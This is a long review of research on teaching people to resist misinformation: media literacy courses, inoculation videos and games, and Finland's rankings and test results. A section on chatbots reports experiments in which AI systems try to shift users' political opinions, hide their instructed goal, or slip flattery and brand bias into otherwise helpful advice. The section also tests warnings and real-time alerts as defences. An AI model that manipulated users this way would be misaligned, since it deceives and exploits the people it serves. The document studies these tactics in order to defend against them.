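When AI can argue well for any conclusion, people have to rely more on judging sources, and schools could teach them how. Media literacy teaching has spread quickly since 2016. New Jersey requires it from kindergarten onwards, and California, Estonia and Finland have made similar efforts. These programmes often run for months, but researchers have mostly tested lessons that last minutes. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) lists six earlier experiments. The shortest lesson was a single tweet, and the longest took an hour.

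### Tips on a screen

The best-known short lesson is Facebook's "Tips to Spot False News", which the company showed to users in 14 countries in 2017. In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (2020), Guess, Lerner and colleagues gave ten of these tips to a random group of Americans and six similar ones to a random group of Indians. One tip was to be sceptical of shocking headlines. Participants then rated the accuracy of published headlines, some from mainstream outlets and others that fact-checkers had found false.

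In the United States, tips for spotting false news reduced the share of people who thought a false headline was accurate from 32% to 24%. Belief in mainstream headlines fell from 57% to 55%. The tips mainly affected headlines that already looked doubtful, as they should. About three weeks later, a third of the improvement in telling mainstream headlines from false ones remained.

The effect was weaker in an online sample in India, where three-quarters of participants had degrees. Belief in false headlines fell from 49% to 44% and in mainstream ones from 63% to 60%, and the researchers detected no effect in a second survey a few weeks later. Participants seemed to become more doubtful of headlines in general. Many had not absorbed the tips, since only 28% answered all the questions about them correctly, compared with 66% in the United States.

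Interviewers also took the tips to homes in a largely rural part of Uttar Pradesh, in northern India, where 6% of participants had a degree and 11% used WhatsApp. The tips had no measurable effect there, even though this group believed 62% of the false headlines, more than either of the other samples did.

Even in the United States, where participants' ratings improved, Guess and colleagues found no measurable change in visits to false, mainstream or fact-checking sites among those whose web-browsing records they had. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* suggests a reason. If most people can already recognise false news when asked to, lessons in spotting it may achieve less than changing people's incentives or the way platforms present news.

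### An hour at home and four months of classes

A lack of skills is a bigger obstacle in some places. In Bihar, India's poorest state, 55% of the untrained students in Amar and colleagues' trial thought exorcism could cure snake bites. Two trials there tested more than a list of tips.

During India's 2019 general election, Badrinathan (2021), in *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, sent interviewers to the homes of people in the city of Gaya who had WhatsApp on their own phones. In up to an hour, the interviewers taught them to trace photographs with a reverse image search and use a fact-checking website, and corrected four false political stories. A comparison group learned about plastic pollution instead. Two weeks later, the interviewers returned with 14 more stories, 12 of them false. On average, the lesson made no detectable difference to how well people recognised the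 false ones. Supporters of the governing party, the BJP, became slightly worse at recognising false stories that favoured it, and other people became slightly better.

In the 2020 working-paper version, Badrinathan gives several possible reasons. The lesson was about politics and took place when party loyalties were strongest and campaigners were knocking on doors several times a day. Fewer than 5% of people still believed the corrected stories straight after the lesson, so there may have been an early effect that faded before the interviewers returned. People also already recognised about 10 of the 12 false stories, which left little room for improvement.

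The second trial, by Amar and colleagues, was much more intensive. They worked with a state agency to offer a free course to students aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages. Half the villages got four 90-minute classes on misinformation over 14 weeks, with homework, and the other half got classes in conversational English. The misinformation classes used only health examples. Students learned how biases affect beliefs, how to judge a source, and how to respond when an older relative shares a false story. They practised responding to relatives by acting out a family dinner.

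Afterwards, these students were better at telling true claims from false ones, including claims the classes had never covered, with the typical student moving from the 50th to the 61st percentile. They also trusted unreliable sources less and were less hesitant about vaccines. Most of the gain in discernment remained four months later. The students were also 0.31 standard deviations better at judging political stories from the 2024 election, although the course had avoided politics. One parent of each student in the follow-up also took the test, and the parents of trained students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher.

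| Trial | Teaching | People in the first survey | First effect on discernment | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, United States | Ten tips | 4,907 | Gap between true and false 26.5% wider | A third of the gain left after about three weeks |
| Guess and colleagues, India online | Six tips | 3,273 | Gap about 17% wider | None detectable |
| Guess and colleagues, rural India | Six tips, face to face | 3,744 | None detectable | None detectable |
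| Badrinathan, Bihar | One home visit | 1,306 | Not measured | None detectable after two weeks |
| Amar and colleagues, Bihar | Four classes and homework | 13,592 | 0.32 standard deviations | 0.26 after about four months |

The course changed judgement more than behaviour. In a lottery for a free subscription, trained students were no more likely to choose a newspaper over an entertainment magazine. They were also no more likely, overall, to volunteer as "truth ambassadors" to help the local government correct rumours. The boys became more willing to take such steps, but the girls did not. Amar and colleagues attribute this difference to norms that discourage girls from confronting people or acting in public. The researchers wanted to track whether families got vaccinated but could not get the data.

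### Why the classes worked

Amar and colleagues attribute the gains to repetition, discussion with classmates, and teachers' authority to set norms. Each class reviewed the earlier ones. Students who attended only one class showed no gain, and most outcomes improved only after three classes, though keener students probably attended more often. Students took the handouts and homework home, which may explain how their parents learned.

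The course also taught the background knowledge that students needed to use media literacy tips. Advice to check the source is little use to someone who does not know which sources are reliable, so the teachers explained, for example, that government health workers were a good source of health information. Only one student in nine owned a phone, so a campaign on Facebook would have missed most of them.

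The two Bihar trials differed in audience and subject as well as hours. One taught adults about politics during an election, and the other taught teenagers about health. The teenagers' classes helped supporters of every party about equally, perhaps because health was less divisive. The misinformation teachers may also have been unusually good, since a partner organisation chose 50 of them from 400 applicants, while the English teachers came through a different process.

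Two meta-analyses also found larger effects from several sessions of media literacy teaching than from one. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (Huang, Jia and Yu, 2024) combined 49 experiments with 81,155 participants. *Media Literacy Interventions* (Jeong, Cho and Hwang, 2012) covered 51 earlier programmes on a wider range of media topics.

The size of Huang and colleagues' average effects is harder to believe. They report an improvement in discernment of 0.76 standard deviations, more than twice what four months of classes achieved in Bihar. Belief in misinformation fell by only 0.27 standard deviations, while sharing of it fell by 1.04. College students responded more strongly than people recruited online, so a national programme would probably have a smaller effect than a campus experiment. Missing studies may also inflate the averages. *Using Psychological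 Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* warns, in its discussion of health literacy, that studies with disappointing results may never be published. It also cites a review of community programmes that found only seven usable studies among 1,117 articles, too few to guide national policy.

### Doubt about true news

The main criticism of media literacy teaching is that it can lead people to doubt everything. According to Levine's truth-default theory, people normally assume that others are telling the truth. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* explains that suspicion makes people better at recognising false messages but worse at recognising true ones. In the American trial *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism*, teaching people to judge health news made them more doubtful of both accurate and inaccurate cancer stories.

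Survey experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong tested two kinds of media literacy tips. Ordinary tips on spotting misinformation slightly reduced Americans' belief in false claims and did not measurably increase their doubts about true ones. Tips on spotting biased news, which the researchers had designed to cause less scepticism, made Americans and Poles more doubtful of true claims without reducing their belief in false ones. Neither kind measurably improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. When the researchers surveyed the Americans again a week later, all the effects had disappeared.

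When most of what people see is true, general scepticism causes more errors than it prevents. If 950 of every 1,000 items are true, a lesson that makes someone 10 percentage points less likely to believe any given item leads her to reject 95 more true items and only 5 more false ones. With this mix, a lesson increases the number of correct judgements only if it reduces belief in false items by more than 19 times as many percentage points as it reduces belief in true ones.

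The American media literacy tips reduced belief in false headlines by 8 percentage points and in mainstream ones by 2. Among 1,000 items, 50 of them false, people would therefore reject 4 more false items and 19 more true ones. On these figures, the tips would do more good than harm only if more than a fifth of what people saw was false.

Guess and colleagues made a more favourable estimate from Americans' browsing records. They estimated that people would judge 64.6% of stories correctly with the tips and 62.9% without them. One reason is that Americans read mostly well-known outlets, and the tips may have made people slightly more confident in those. They also assumed that people see more bad information than in the example. Without the tips, dubious stories that people believed made up 6.1% of everything they read, so the total share of dubious stories must have been higher.

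Both calculations treat every mistake as equally harmful. Someone who wrongly doubts an ordinary news report usually loses little, while a customer who believes a false rumour about her bank may lose a great deal. But in a panic, wrongly doubting a true statement from the central bank is just as dangerous as believing the rumour.

Altay and Pfänder also point out that the usual measure of discernment mixes the ability to tell true from false with a general readiness to believe. Suppose someone believes 90% of true items and 50% of false ones, a gap of 40 points. Under a standard statistical model, these figures could fall to 78% and 31% if she demanded more evidence before believing anything. The gap would grow to 47 points, although she had become no better at telling true from false.

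This could exaggerate the gains in Bihar, where nearly everyone already believed the true claims, such as that handwashing prevents infections. Just after the course, students were slightly more doubtful of true claims. Four months later, Amar and colleagues could no longer detect this increase in doubt, but belief in false claims was still clearly lower. Greater scepticism alone would probably have reduced belief in true claims too. The researchers also think a little more scepticism is healthy in India, where prominent news channels passed off video-game footage as real combat during the 2025 conflict with Pakistan.

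Teaching can also aim to build trust. Altay, De Angelis and Hoes (2024), in *Media literacy tips promoting reliable news improve discernment and enhance trust*, gave 3,919 Americans tips that encouraged scepticism of false news, trust in reliable news, or both. The three versions had similar effects on discernment, but the trust-building tips also raised trust in traditional media. The combined tips worked best when 75% of the news items were true. This was the most realistic mix tested, though it still contained far more false news than most people see.

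*Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* reports a Hungarian experiment that also avoided the problem. It encouraged participants to see themselves as their family's expert on misinformation. Four weeks later, they believed less false political news and just as much true news as before. Their discernment improved only slightly, and one of the paper's two statistical tests did not support the improvement. It was clear only for pro-government stories, which is encouraging in a country whose government has great influence over the media.

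### Spotting AI-made images

Most literacy lessons predate realistic AI images, which people are bad at recognising without help. *What you see is not what you get anymore* reviews several studies. In one, people judging whether faces were real or AI-made were right 48.2% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and 59% of the time after learning about common flaws in AI images. In another, with more than 50,000 participants, people recognised 76% of AI images, but these included full figures and group scenes, which may contain more obvious mistakes than a single face.

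*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, published in 2025, supports the first study's findings. Before training, ordinary people did worse than chance because they often took AI faces for real ones. Super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, did about as well as chance. After a short lesson on the flaws in AI faces and some practice with feedback, both groups improved by a similar amount.

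However, the gains from training can be small, and training can have drawbacks. In another 2025 trial of 184 people, *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, those who had a short lesson were 2.79 percentage points more accurate than those who had none. They got better at recognising AI faces but worse at recognising real ones, which is the same problem as with news. Another experiment that year, though, found that brief tips on visual flaws did not reduce people's trust in real images.

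*Is this real?*, a 2026 study comparing people and software, found that people detected deepfake videos better than software did, while software did better with still images. People with stronger internet skills were better at telling fake videos from real ones, so teaching those skills might help, although the study did not test this.

Lessons that teach people to spot visual flaws also go out of date, because the makers of image generators are trying to remove those flaws. The studies used images and videos from 2025 or earlier. Recognizing an AI image does not settle whether its message is true, since a charity may illustrate an accurate appeal with an AI picture and a swindler can put a false caption on a real photograph.

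A more durable approach is what professional fact-checkers call lateral reading. They leave an item to see what other sources say about the claim, instead of studying the item closely. Someone who sees a video of the central bank's governor announcing a collapse could check the bank's website and two news outlets, however realistic the video looks. Guess and colleagues recommended testing this method because it might have larger or longer-lasting effects than tips. Lateral reading would also help people catch chatbots' errors, which participants in the persuasion experiments largely failed to notice.

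### Teaching a whole country

At current budgets, most people will never take a good course. *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation* (Stainfield, Weaver and colleagues, 2024) reports that UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, ran 26 media literacy programmes in 59 countries and regions in 2022 and 2023 for just under $5 million, or about $85,000 for each country or region. At the Bihar course's cost of $4.84 per student, that $5 million would have paid for about a million students, while Bihar alone has 127 million people.

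The cost is modest for a single government. A country where a million people turn 15 each year could teach them all for about $5 million a year at Indian prices. Amar and colleagues think the course could cost less than $1 per student, excluding setup costs, if ordinary school teachers taught it. But they avoided using those teachers because many were overworked or often absent, and they recruited only families who were interested. A compulsory version in ordinary schools would be cheaper but might work less well.

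Time is a bigger obstacle than money. Suppose a country gives the course to every 15-year-old, each year group is the same size, and people live to 80. After ten years, about 11% of adults would have taken it, and reaching half would take about 34 years. If trained adults kept an advantage of 0.3 standard deviations, the national average would be only about 0.03 standard deviations higher after the first decade. Parents who learn from their children could speed this up considerably, but the follow-up tested the parents only once.

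The effect may also fade before students become adults. It fell from 0.32 to 0.26 standard deviations in about four months. At that rate, it would halve in just over a year and be about 0.05 after three years. It might instead level off as people keep using what they have learned, and the two figures are close enough that the true decline could be much smaller. Schools could still afford a course that needs repeating every year or two, but it would be difficult to offer to adults. Adults could get tips on their phones, or training that warns them about manipulation techniques before they meet them, but Guess and colleagues advise repeating even simple tips regularly.

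A cheap course that any government can copy is unlikely to give one society a lasting lead, but the ability to teach it well is harder to copy. Amar and colleagues expect similar courses to work in places with engaging schools and trusted institutions. They warn against assuming the same elsewhere, because they designed their trial to make up for Bihar's weak schools. If they are right, media literacy teaching would help most in countries that already have such schools and institutions, and could widen the gap between them and the rest.

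## What inoculation against manipulation achieves

Inoculation, or prebunking, may give people in a couple of minutes some of the protection of a good media literacy course, which takes months and needs trained teachers. A Google campaign in Germany has already reached 21 million people with prebunking.

### One claim or one trick

The American psychologist William McGuire proposed the idea in 1961. He thought people would easily give up beliefs that nearly everyone shares and nobody attacks, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after meals, because they had never needed to defend them. In the same way, a body has no immunity to a germ it has never been exposed to. So he gave students weak arguments against such a belief, together with replies, before they faced a strong attack on it. A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites, confirmed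 that the method works in many settings and that the resistance extends to arguments not included in the treatment.

The modern version of inoculation warns people that someone may try to mislead them, shows them a weakened example of the attempt, and explains what is wrong with it.

Some inoculations target a single false claim. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, tested one against a misleading petition that suggests scientists disagree about whether humans are warming the climate. People who read only the petition lowered their estimate of the share of experts who agree, from 84% to 80%. People who read an inoculation message before the petition raised theirs from 85% to 92%.

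This kind of inoculation works only if somebody knows which falsehood is coming. Taiwan's authorities can warn voters about the rumours they expect before an election, but a central bank cannot warn the public about a rumour it has not foreseen. Sander van der Linden and Jon Roozenbeek, psychologists at the University of Cambridge, therefore tried to inoculate people against the techniques that many falsehoods share. This broader protection seems weaker, as Maertens and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which inoculation against specific content had larger effects than inoculation against techniques.

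### A game and five videos

The best-known inoculation against manipulation techniques is Bad News, a free browser game that more than a million people have played. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes how players spread misinformation on an imitation of Twitter, trying to gain followers without losing credibility. The game rewards six tactics: discrediting opponents, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, impersonating people, spreading conspiracy theories and trolling.

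In the first evaluation, players rated false headlines 0.52 standard deviations less reliable after the game than before. These players had chosen to take part, and there was no control group. *Good News about Bad News* reports a similar effect, 0.60, in a randomised trial.

A game reaches only people who want to play it, so the Cambridge team and Google's Jigsaw unit made five videos of about 90 seconds each. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of the videos on 6,464 Americans. Each video warns viewers about a manipulation technique, explains it, and illustrates it with something harmless, such as a scene from the cartoon Family Guy. Participants then saw invented social media posts, some using the technique and others making a similar point neutrally. The researchers compared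 how well these viewers and people who had watched an unrelated video could tell the two kinds of post apart.

| Technique in the video | Spotting the technique | Judging which posts to trust | Deciding which posts to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| False choices | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.11 (could be chance) |
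| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

On average, an inoculation video moved the typical viewer from the 50th to about the 69th percentile at spotting the manipulation technique it covered, but only to about the 58th at judging which posts to trust and the 57th at deciding what to share. These two smaller gains apply to manipulative posts, which are not necessarily false.

Roozenbeek and colleagues also ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements, and about 967,000 people watched one. Within a day, some viewers answered a single question about which technique a headline used. They were right more often than similar users who had not seen the video. The difference was at most about 4.5 percentage points (Cohen's *h* = 0.09), slightly less than the minimum the researchers had set in advance as worthwhile.

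### Using the lesson without being asked

Nobody asks users of a real feed to look for emotional manipulation. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people apply the lesson unprompted. In its four experiments, 3,832 participants scrolled through a simulated feed, watched either the emotional-language video or an unrelated one partway through, and then kept scrolling.

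When the feed contained real tweets, the video had almost no effect on how long people looked at emotional posts or on whether they liked or shared them. It also failed with invented posts that used a variety of manipulation techniques. It reduced sharing only when every post in the feed came from the set written to test emotional manipulation, and then only by 0.16 standard deviations. People seem to apply the video's lesson when the rest of the feed reminds them of it.

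In a more encouraging simulation, McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, showed real misinformation posts to 2,430 people in the UK and found that inoculation reduced engagement with the posts more than "false" labels did. Inoculation may also change what people choose to read. Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, found that it put people off unreliable sources but did not neutralise the misinformation itself.

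In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) tested whether inoculation changes people's behaviour on an actual platform. They bought Twitter advertisements aimed at followers of accounts that had posted misinformation, and detected no benefit. In their first campaign, 0.47% of the tweets with links led to unreliable sites in both the group targeted with the inoculation video and the control group.

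But the campaigns could hardly have detected an effect. Twitter deliberately blurred the targeting to protect privacy, so only about 7.5% of the people in the sample could have seen a video. If the video had cut viewers' links to unreliable sites by a fifth, the rate across the whole sample would have fallen only from 0.47% to 0.463%. The researchers also showed that changing which periods before and after the advertisement they compared could produce statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Positive results from other field studies deserve caution if the researchers did not choose the periods in advance.

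### Better judgement or more doubt

The most serious criticism is that the games teach general scepticism rather than discernment. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five earlier studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!, using a method from signal detection theory. This estimates roughly how often a person would rate a randomly chosen true headline above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 50%. If someone becomes equally suspicious of everything, all her ratings fall but their order stays the same, so the figure does not change.

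Where the true and false headlines were comparable, the games did not improve players' ability to tell them apart, and made them more inclined to call everything false. In the randomised trial of Bad News with the effect of 0.60, this analysis found that players' ability to tell true from false improved by 0.09 standard deviations, which could be chance, while their general tendency to doubt rose by 0.47.

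Seabrooke and colleagues then examined the strongest result in the game's favour. In an Indian study of 1,002 people, players had become 0.45 standard deviations better at telling true headlines from false ones. But everyone had seen one set of headlines before the game and a second set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. When Seabrooke and colleagues varied the order of the two sets among 150 Indian participants, the game made no detectable difference. Participants' chance of rating a true headline above a false one was 73% before the game and 72% after.

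The proponents replied with a larger analysis of the same kind. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more sceptical in general. However, Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all 33 experiments come from the proponents' own extended research group. If the experiments share a flaw, such as false items that are unrealistically easy to recognise, adding more of them does not correct it. Stafford counts the experiments by Hoes and colleagues as independent evidence against inoculation, but the common remedies they tested did not include inoculation.

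The two sides' results differ less than their conclusions. In most of the earlier trials of Bad News for which Seabrooke and colleagues list an effect size, players became slightly better at telling true from false, usually by 0.2 standard deviations or less. Their own trial was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably. A small real improvement would fit most of the evidence, which leaves the question of whether that improvement justifies the extra doubt about true news. Seabrooke and colleagues think the game underperforms partly because it teaches little about recognising true news, and because respectable newspapers also use some of the techniques it warns about.

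Newer lessons try to address this. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* tests a lesson on 13 groups of persuasion strategies, identified from 214,646 fact-checked claims. The lesson also reminds people that a persuasive technique does not make a claim false. Among 749 Americans, those who got the lesson believed true claims as much as those who did not. The lesson widened the gap between their ratings of true and AI-written false claims by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, which could be chance. For claims about unfamiliar subjects, the gain was 0.42 points. This is more encouraging than the average gain, because customers hearing a new rumour about their bank are in a similar position.

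The reminder may be essential. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model received the lesson without it, the gap between the model's ratings of true and false claims halved, because it rated the true ones lower. With the reminder, the gap more than doubled. An AI adviser trained to look for manipulation could therefore become worse at recognising the truth unless its developers check for this.

### Forgetting and boosters

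Maertens and colleagues ran five experiments with 11,759 people to find out how long inoculation lasts.

| Type of inoculation | Effect straight after | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about one climate claim | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bad News game | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be chance) | None detectable | None detectable |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 | 0.44 with the best booster |

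The rows measure different things, so only the changes within each row are comparable. The game's score covered only how people rated misleading posts, so some of what faded may have been general scepticism. The video figures in the table come from the last of three experiments, but Maertens and colleagues also write that the effects of videos were no longer statistically significant within two weeks. The Twitter researchers cite work in which the effect of the same video faded within 48 hours.

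McGuire's theory gives a large role to threat, because people who feel that someone may mislead them should be motivated to defend themselves. Maertens and colleagues found that memory mattered more. People who remembered the lesson best also resisted misinformation best, and the effect faded roughly along the usual forgetting curve. Motivation helped mainly by making people remember more.

The boosters, which people watched about nine days after the first video, support this explanation. One reminded viewers of the threat of misinformation without explaining the technique again. It improved neither memory nor motivation, and after a month its viewers did little better than people who had no booster. Another explained the technique again without the warning, and after a month its viewers did at least as well as people who had just seen the original video. Repeating the whole video also improved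 memory but protected people no better than the warning alone, so memory cannot be the full explanation.

A country would therefore have to keep repeating the lesson. The Twitter campaigns cost about 11 cents per video view. At that price, showing a video every month to 50 million adults would cost about $66 million a year, if the advertisements could reach all of them. A rich country could afford that, but it is a lot to spend on a lesson that people may not apply when they scroll.

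### Other remedies

Roozenbeek and colleagues' videos improved people's judgement of which posts to trust by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about the same as the 0.20 by which digital literacy tips improved detection of false headlines. The researchers compared their videos favourably with the tips, but they used the videos' effect on spotting manipulation techniques, which is a less fair comparison.

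*Combating misinformation*, a megastudy of 33,233 Americans, avoids this problem by testing nine prominent remedies in the same setting with the same headlines. A wide variety of them improved people's ability to tell true headlines from false or misleading ones, so the gains do not depend on any single psychological mechanism. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also describe the evidence as mixed on whether it is better to refute a falsehood before or after people hear it. A government therefore has little reason to rely on inoculation alone.

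The effects can also be narrow. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, an inoculation that focused on accuracy made people 0.11 standard deviations better at recognising false statements that argued for delaying climate action. It did not change how well they judged the other three kinds of statement, including true ones. This result came from an exploratory analysis, but a government should want inoculation to work this way, with a small gain against the intended target and no loss of belief in the truth.

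### Warnings about chatbots

Inoculating people against manipulation by chatbots is harder. A video can teach people to notice a scapegoat or a false choice, but chatbots persuade mainly with facts and may manipulate people by leaving out some true ones.

Even so, a simple warning seems to help. In two experiments reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked about politics with a chatbot that tried to change their minds. Some were first warned that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side. This was only the first part of an inoculation, since it included no weakened example or refutation. Without the warning, people's views shifted by an average of roughly eight points out of 100, and the warning cut that shift by about half. Also telling people which side the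 chatbot would argue for added no detectable protection.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compares a warning of this kind with the disclosure that the EU's AI Act has required since August 2026, under which companies must tell people when they are talking to an AI system. In the experiment, which involved 1,500 British adults, the chatbot argued for a policy using facts and evidence.

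| What participants saw | Shift in opinion out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no difference because almost everyone already knew they were talking to a chatbot. The fuller disclosure also told participants that the chatbot had instructions to hide its goal, which may explain some of its effect. But a hostile government that runs a chatbot has no reason to be honest about its aims. The general warning is more useful against that threat because a school or broadcaster can give it without knowing who runs a particular chatbot.

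Neither experiment tested whether people still remember the warning weeks later, when a chatbot they use every day gives them manipulative advice. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, came closer to this situation. They asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that mixed ordinary help with manipulation, such as flattery or a bias towards certain brands. Teaching people about these tactics beforehand did not significantly reduce how often they followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations. Alerts shown at the moment of manipulation reduced the rate from 72% to 54%. Requiring a written response did not make the alerts more effective.

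The experiment had about 30 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from the advance teaching. But the result fits the evidence on memory, because an alert does not depend on what people remember. It also suggests that software monitoring the conversation could protect people, and a country could give it to everyone if people trusted whoever ran it. Even in the group that the alerts helped, most participants never reported a manipulative message, so people may not need to recognise manipulation themselves to resist it.

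None of these experiments shows that warned people judge better. Orchinik and Rand chose disputed political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so being harder to persuade was neither a mistake nor an improvement. The warning did not measurably reduce people's trust in AI in general, but the researchers have not tested whether it weakens persuasion toward true beliefs, such as a chatbot talking someone out of a conspiracy theory.

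## Finland: what its top ranking shows

Trials of media literacy lessons and inoculation last weeks or months, so they cannot measure what decades of teaching might do for a whole population. Finland has come closest to trying this. Its schools have taught pupils about the media in some form since the 1950s, and it led Europe's best-known ranking of media literacy from 2017 to 2023. Journalists and officials often treat the ranking as proof that the teaching works.

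### From nursery school to the library

Finnish children start learning about the media at the age of three. Rasi-Heikkinen (2025), in *Empowering Through Literacy*, explains that the national curricula include media literacy in broader skills, such as "multiliteracy", that teachers of every subject have to cover. Schools have no separate subject for it. According to the OECD note *Media literacy education system*, pupils study famous propaganda campaigns, advertising and misleading statistics, and make their own messages for classmates to analyse.

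A government action plan brought the first media education curriculum into schools in 2004. In 2013, the education ministry issued national guidelines aimed mainly at children and young people. A new policy in 2019 covered all ages, and the ministry is now revising it because security and technology have changed. Libraries, adult education centres, pensioners' associations and the public broadcaster Yle teach adults media literacy, often with public money. In 2024, the newspaper Helsingin Sanomat helped produce an "ABC Book of Media Literacy" for every 15-year-old entering upper secondary school.

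Teachers now have to cover AI too. When the Associated Press visited a Helsinki primary school in December 2025, ten-year-olds who already knew how to check news stories were learning to recognise AI-made pictures and videos. Martha Turnbull, who studies foreign influence at a European research centre in Helsinki, told the agency that such fakes were still fairly easy to spot but might soon become harder to detect.

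The system also has gaps. Rasi-Heikkinen reports that teacher training covers media literacy only to a limited extent, and that the amount varies between universities. Many teachers did not understand what multiliteracy meant or how to teach it, so two government agencies published more detailed guidance in 2022. Courses for adults often miss the oldest people, migrants, and poor or rural pensioners.

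### What the index measures

The ranking is the Media Literacy Index, which a Bulgarian policy institute has published since 2017. Finland came first in all six editions up to 2023. In November 2025, Monocle's *What other countries can learn from Finland's world-beating media literacy* (2025) called the country's top spot "an inevitability". Two months later, Open Society Institute – Sofia's *The Media Literacy Index 2026* (2026) placed Denmark first and Finland second. Those two countries, Ireland and the Netherlands all scored 71 out of 100. The gap is so small that adding up the rounded figures in the index's annex would put Finland ahead of Denmark.

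| What goes into the index | Weight |
|---|---|
| Press freedom, from two international ratings | 40% |
| Reading scores of 15-year-olds | 30% |
| Science and maths scores of 15-year-olds | 10% |
| Enrolment in higher education | 5% |
| Trust in other people | 10% |
| Online participation in politics | 5% |

The index does not measure whether people believe falsehoods or whether schools teach media literacy. If Finland dropped all its media literacy lessons, its score would fall only if exam results or another indicator fell too. The institute says it measures "predictors of media literacy". Bulgarian National Radio's *Bulgarians most susceptible to disinformation in the EU* nevertheless concluded from an earlier edition that Bulgarians believe misinformation the most, which the index cannot show.

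Using the index as evidence that Finnish education works is also partly circular. The institute justifies giving schooling so much weight by citing the Finnish government's belief that education protects the country. Finland then scores well, and commentators credit its schools.

The scores are relative, so a country can rise in the ranking while its own results get worse. The 2026 edition uses exam results from 2022. In the 2025 tests, Finland's average reading score fell by 16 points and Denmark's by 29, so Finland could regain first place once the ranking uses those results.

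The institute compared its scores with two sets of opinion surveys. People in high-scoring countries avoid the news less and worry more about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Neither set tested whether people believe false claims, and fear of Russia may come from experience. Georgia ranks 38th of 41, yet its people are very worried, because Russia has occupied part of their country since 2008.

### How Finnish adults do when tested

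Better evidence comes from *The OECD Truth Quest Survey* (Lesher, Pawelec and Fogarassy, 2024), which tested 40,765 adults in 21 countries, 1,902 of them in Finland. Participants saw 28 claims about health, the environment and international affairs in a simulated social media feed and marked each one true or false. Finland came first with 66% correct. The average was 60%, and Brazil came last with 54%.

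Finland's lead over the average country is fewer than two correct answers out of 28. The scoring also favoured people inclined to doubt, because the main set had 36 false claims and 18 true ones. If participants saw true and false claims in those proportions, someone who called everything false would have scored 67%, slightly more than the Finns.

General scepticism does not explain Finland's result, however. Finns accepted 56% of the true claims, the same as the average across all countries, but only 26% of the disinformation (deliberate falsehoods), compared with an average of 36%. The gap between these two rates, the measure of discernment used so far, was 30 points for Finns and 20 on average. This is the best available sign that Finns are better at telling true from false.

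Finns did less well with accurate text written by AI. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote some of the claims, and Finland had one of the lowest scores for recognising that its true claims were true. Participants also judged one true claim that a person had written but that was labelled as AI-generated. Among Finns who thought AI would improve their lives, 69% accepted the claim, compared with 48% of those who disagreed. Many Finns seem to have judged the label rather than the claim, a habit that could become harmful as AI writes more of the accurate information people need.

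The test left out COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine because claims about them were too well known or controversial. The results are therefore weak evidence of how Finns would handle the Russian propaganda that worries their government most. International affairs was also their weakest subject, at 63% compared with 68% for each of the others.

If school lessons were the main reason for Finland's result, younger Finns should do clearly better than older ones. A Finn who was 40 at the time of the test had left compulsory school before the 2004 curriculum. Lesher and colleagues found little difference between age groups within countries, except in the United States. Adult courses may have helped older Finns catch up, but a simpler explanation is that something besides the recent curriculum helps Finns of all ages.

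### How Finnish pupils do

Smaller studies that tested pupils' judgement found weaker results. In one, 426 pupils aged 12 and 13 assessed two web pages about health, one academic and one commercial. Only about half questioned the credibility of the commercial page, and 19% fully recognised its bias. *Online inquiry requires criticality*, published by the Finnish fact-checking organisation Faktabaari, reports that only about a quarter of 265 sixth graders saw that personal experience cannot prove a cause. In a study of more than 300 older pupils, the method they used least was comparing several sources, which professional fact-checkers rely on.

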